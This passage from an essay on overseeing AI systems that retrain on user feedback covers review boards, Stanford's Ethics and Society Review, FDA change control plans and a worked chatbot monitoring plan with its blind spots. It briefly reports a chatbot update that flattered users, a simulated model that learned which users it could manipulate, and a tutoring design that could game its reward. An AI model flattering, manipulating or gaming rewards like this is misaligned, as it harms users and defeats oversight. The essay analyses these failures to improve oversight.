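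A board paid by the company could approve whatever the company wants. A member who blocks a profitable launch costs colleagues money, while there is no record of the harm prevented. Calo conceded that companies would have many opportunities to game the system, but thought that having to consider the ethics systematically would still improve their behaviour. The April 2025 update gives reason to doubt this, because specialists at OpenAI had considered the problem and the company launched the model anyway.

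Hiring an outside board would solve only part of this. The Institute for Progress argues that independent IRBs are less exposed to an institution's internal politics and gain expertise by reviewing many similar studies. But it also says they compete on speed and service, which brings back the problem of boards that depend on fees.

Calo's safe harbour is more promising because it would give a company a reason to want a board strict enough to satisfy the FTC. It would work only if the FTC read the board's records and withdrew protection from companies whose boards approved everything. Otherwise it could make things worse by protecting companies whose review was a formality.

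His fast track also has the same flaw as Facebook's. It sorts projects by what the company intends, and OpenAI intended to help people with the update that made its model flatter them.

### Stanford's condition on research grants

IRBs do not consider a study's wider effects, and much AI research involves no human subjects. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the Ethics and Society Review, a process Stanford created to cover this gap. They drew on a Microsoft Research programme, started in 2013, that considers effects on communities and societies as well as individuals. In *Disrupting IRB*, Tsai (2015) described Microsoft Research's own submission system, which was designed around the needs of people doing research on the web.

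The Stanford review is a condition of getting money from a large AI institute at the university:

1. Applicants add a statement to their proposal about risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also explain how they will change their design to reduce those risks.
2. The institute decides on merit which proposals it would like to fund.
3. At least two faculty members from different fields read each of these proposals and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying ones.
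4. The panel clears a project or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute takes the final decision.

Applicants had to add the second half of the statement because some early ones named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

One project proposed AI tutors that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that such a system could earn the highest reward by focusing on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to work with experts in educational equity throughout the project. The panel found this problem with the reward signal before anyone built the system, when it was much easier to fix than it would have been once students were using it.

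Another team wanted to use a sensor to detect stress at work, and the panel worried that employers might use it for surveillance. The team promised to explain the importance of its privacy protections in every paper it published. This commitment was less useful, because a company that later sold the sensor to employers could ignore those papers.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all 6 of the large projects and 10 of the small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. Of the 35 lead researchers on small grants, 23 answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58 percent said it had influenced their project's design. If it influenced none of the other 12 projects, the share of all 35 would be about 38 percent. Bernstein and colleagues also warned that they hadn't measured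 people's attitudes beforehand, and that a few had applied for the grant because of the review.

By November 2024, the panel had considered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million in funding, according to a letter from scholars at Stanford HAI (2024). The most common risks were bias (in 80 percent of projects), deliberate misuse (61 percent) and making existing inequalities worse (60 percent). These figures show which risks the panel and researchers discussed, but not how much harm the reviews prevented. The letter says that when no feasible precaution is good enough, the panel tells the funder that the project's benefits don't outweigh its risks.

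Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could attach a similar condition to permission to hire staff. Computing time would be another obvious choice for a company that trains large models, because training requires it. But Stanford's panel has influence because researchers need money from someone else, while a company that withheld computing time would delay its own product. The Stanford process also reviews projects mainly at the start and then checks them once a year, and a model trained on live users could change hundreds of times between checks.

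### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

The FDA's approach is better suited to software that keeps changing. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later introduce the changes it covers without a new application for each one. These changes can include "continuous learning", in which software updates the model automatically (FDA, 2024).

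A plan has three parts. For an AI model that detects tumours in chest X-rays, the first part might describe retraining the model on images from new types of scanner. The second, the modification protocol, would explain how the company will collect the images, retrain the model and test the result. It would also set the standard each update has to meet, such as finding at least 92 percent of tumours in images from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. An update that found only 90 percent would fall outside the plan, so the company couldn't release it under the earlier approval. According to FDA Law Blog, the protocol also has to cover how the company delivers updates and trains the people who use the device. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of the planned changes.

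The FDA updated its advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which keeps the same three parts. These recommendations aren't binding, but the 2022 law is, and it lets the FDA require a company to give notice if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. Brown and Szewczyk point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that some modifications still need a new submission.

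Pre-approving changes works best when people can agree on what counts as a correct result. According to King & Spalding, 2024 draft guidance on all types of devices advised companies to include "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". A biopsy can show whether an X-ray model was right about a tumour, but no such test exists for a chatbot's advice about whether to leave a marriage. Retraining the chatbot on new ratings could also alter its answers on any subject, even if a company lists the retraining as one specific change.

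Outsiders may also be unable to tell how strict a plan is. According to MedDeviceGuide, a 2026 review of AI devices for radiology found that the public summaries for most devices with a plan did not include what decline in performance would prompt retraining. The full plans may contain this information, but patients can't check.

### A worked plan for a chatbot

The following plan is an illustration with invented numbers. A company has a general chatbot with 100 million daily users and updates it once a day from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The FDA doesn't ordinarily oversee such a product, so the company would have to adopt the plan voluntarily or under a new law.

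The plan lets the company train new weights every day, but it may use ratings only from adults, and those ratings may count for no more than 10 percent of the total reward. The company needs fresh approval to raise that limit, add another reward signal or change how the chatbot uses its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's April 2025 update added a reward signal and changed how the chatbot used memory, so it would have needed approval for both changes.

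Each new version must first pass a test on several thousand invented conversations. In some, the user wants to stop taking a medicine or thinks the television is sending messages. The company keeps these conversations out of training, as the FDA recommends for test data, so that the model can't learn the answers.

If the new version passes, 1 million users get it for a day while another million keep the previous one. The company could begin with volunteers, as OpenAI proposed for its opt-in test phase. Software picks out conversations in which bad advice could be dangerous, and trained graders count the replies that encourage something harmful. If 1 percent of users have a conversation of this kind, each group has 10,000 to grade. Suppose the previous version gives a harmful reply in 2 percent of them, or about 200.

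The company must stop the update if the new version's harmful replies outnumber the old version's by more than a set limit. The table shows how often each of two possible limits would stop the update.

| True rate of harmful replies in the new version | Chance of stopping at more than 40 extra | Chance of stopping at more than 60 extra |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, no worse than before | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2.2% | 16% | 2% |
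| 3% | Over 99% | 97% |

With the limit at 40, the company would mistakenly stop about eight harmless updates a year, compared with about one every two years at 60. A false alarm delays the company by a day or so, while a missed problem can hurt people, so 40 seems the better choice. If the true rate had risen to 3 percent, the test would expose users to about 100 extra harmful replies, while a full release would produce about 10,000 a day.

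Small declines are harder to catch. If five updates in a row each added 0.2 percentage points, the rate would rise from 2 to 3 percent, and there would be roughly a 40 percent chance that all five passed. The plan therefore keeps a third group of 1 million users on a version frozen at the start of each quarter, and the company also compares every new version with that one. The FDA has a similar safeguard. When a company seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, it must use the version the FDA originally cleared, not one changed under a plan.

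An outside monitor would check the counts, read a sample of the conversations and be able to order the company to restore the previous version within 24 hours. Many large drug trials have an independent committee that watches the results in a similar way. A regulator could choose the monitor and pay for it from a fee that doesn't depend on the monitor's decisions, which would partly answer the objection to Calo's boards. The monitor should also be able to act on concerns that don't show up in any number, such as those OpenAI's testers had in April 2025. Because the monitor would read private conversations, the company would have to warn users and remove identifying details first.

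### What the plan would miss

Like OpenAI's A/B test, the plan would miss very rare harms, because a few extra cases would not stand out.

It could also miss harm to a small group. Suppose the update doubled the share of harmful replies, from 2 to 4 percent, for just 2 percent of the people in risky conversations. The total number of harmful replies would rise by about four. The company could look more closely at groups it already knew to be vulnerable, but the people harmed might not belong to any of them. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the model learned which users it could manipulate without being told.

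A day is too short to show whether someone is becoming dependent on a chatbot. The frozen version would help if the company followed the same people for the whole quarter, though the figures might not include anyone who left because the chatbot upset them.

The number of harmful replies could fall even as users got worse. If people confided less in the chatbot, as in the Ash simulations, there would be fewer risky conversations to grade. The company would therefore also have to track the number of risky conversations, though a fall in that number could be a good or a bad sign.

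The plan also wouldn't detect harm to society that doesn't appear in any single conversation. A version that nudged millions of voters slightly towards one party could pass every test, because graders looking for harmful advice would have no reason to count any individual reply as harmful. A panel like Stanford's might raise that possibility before the company trained the model.
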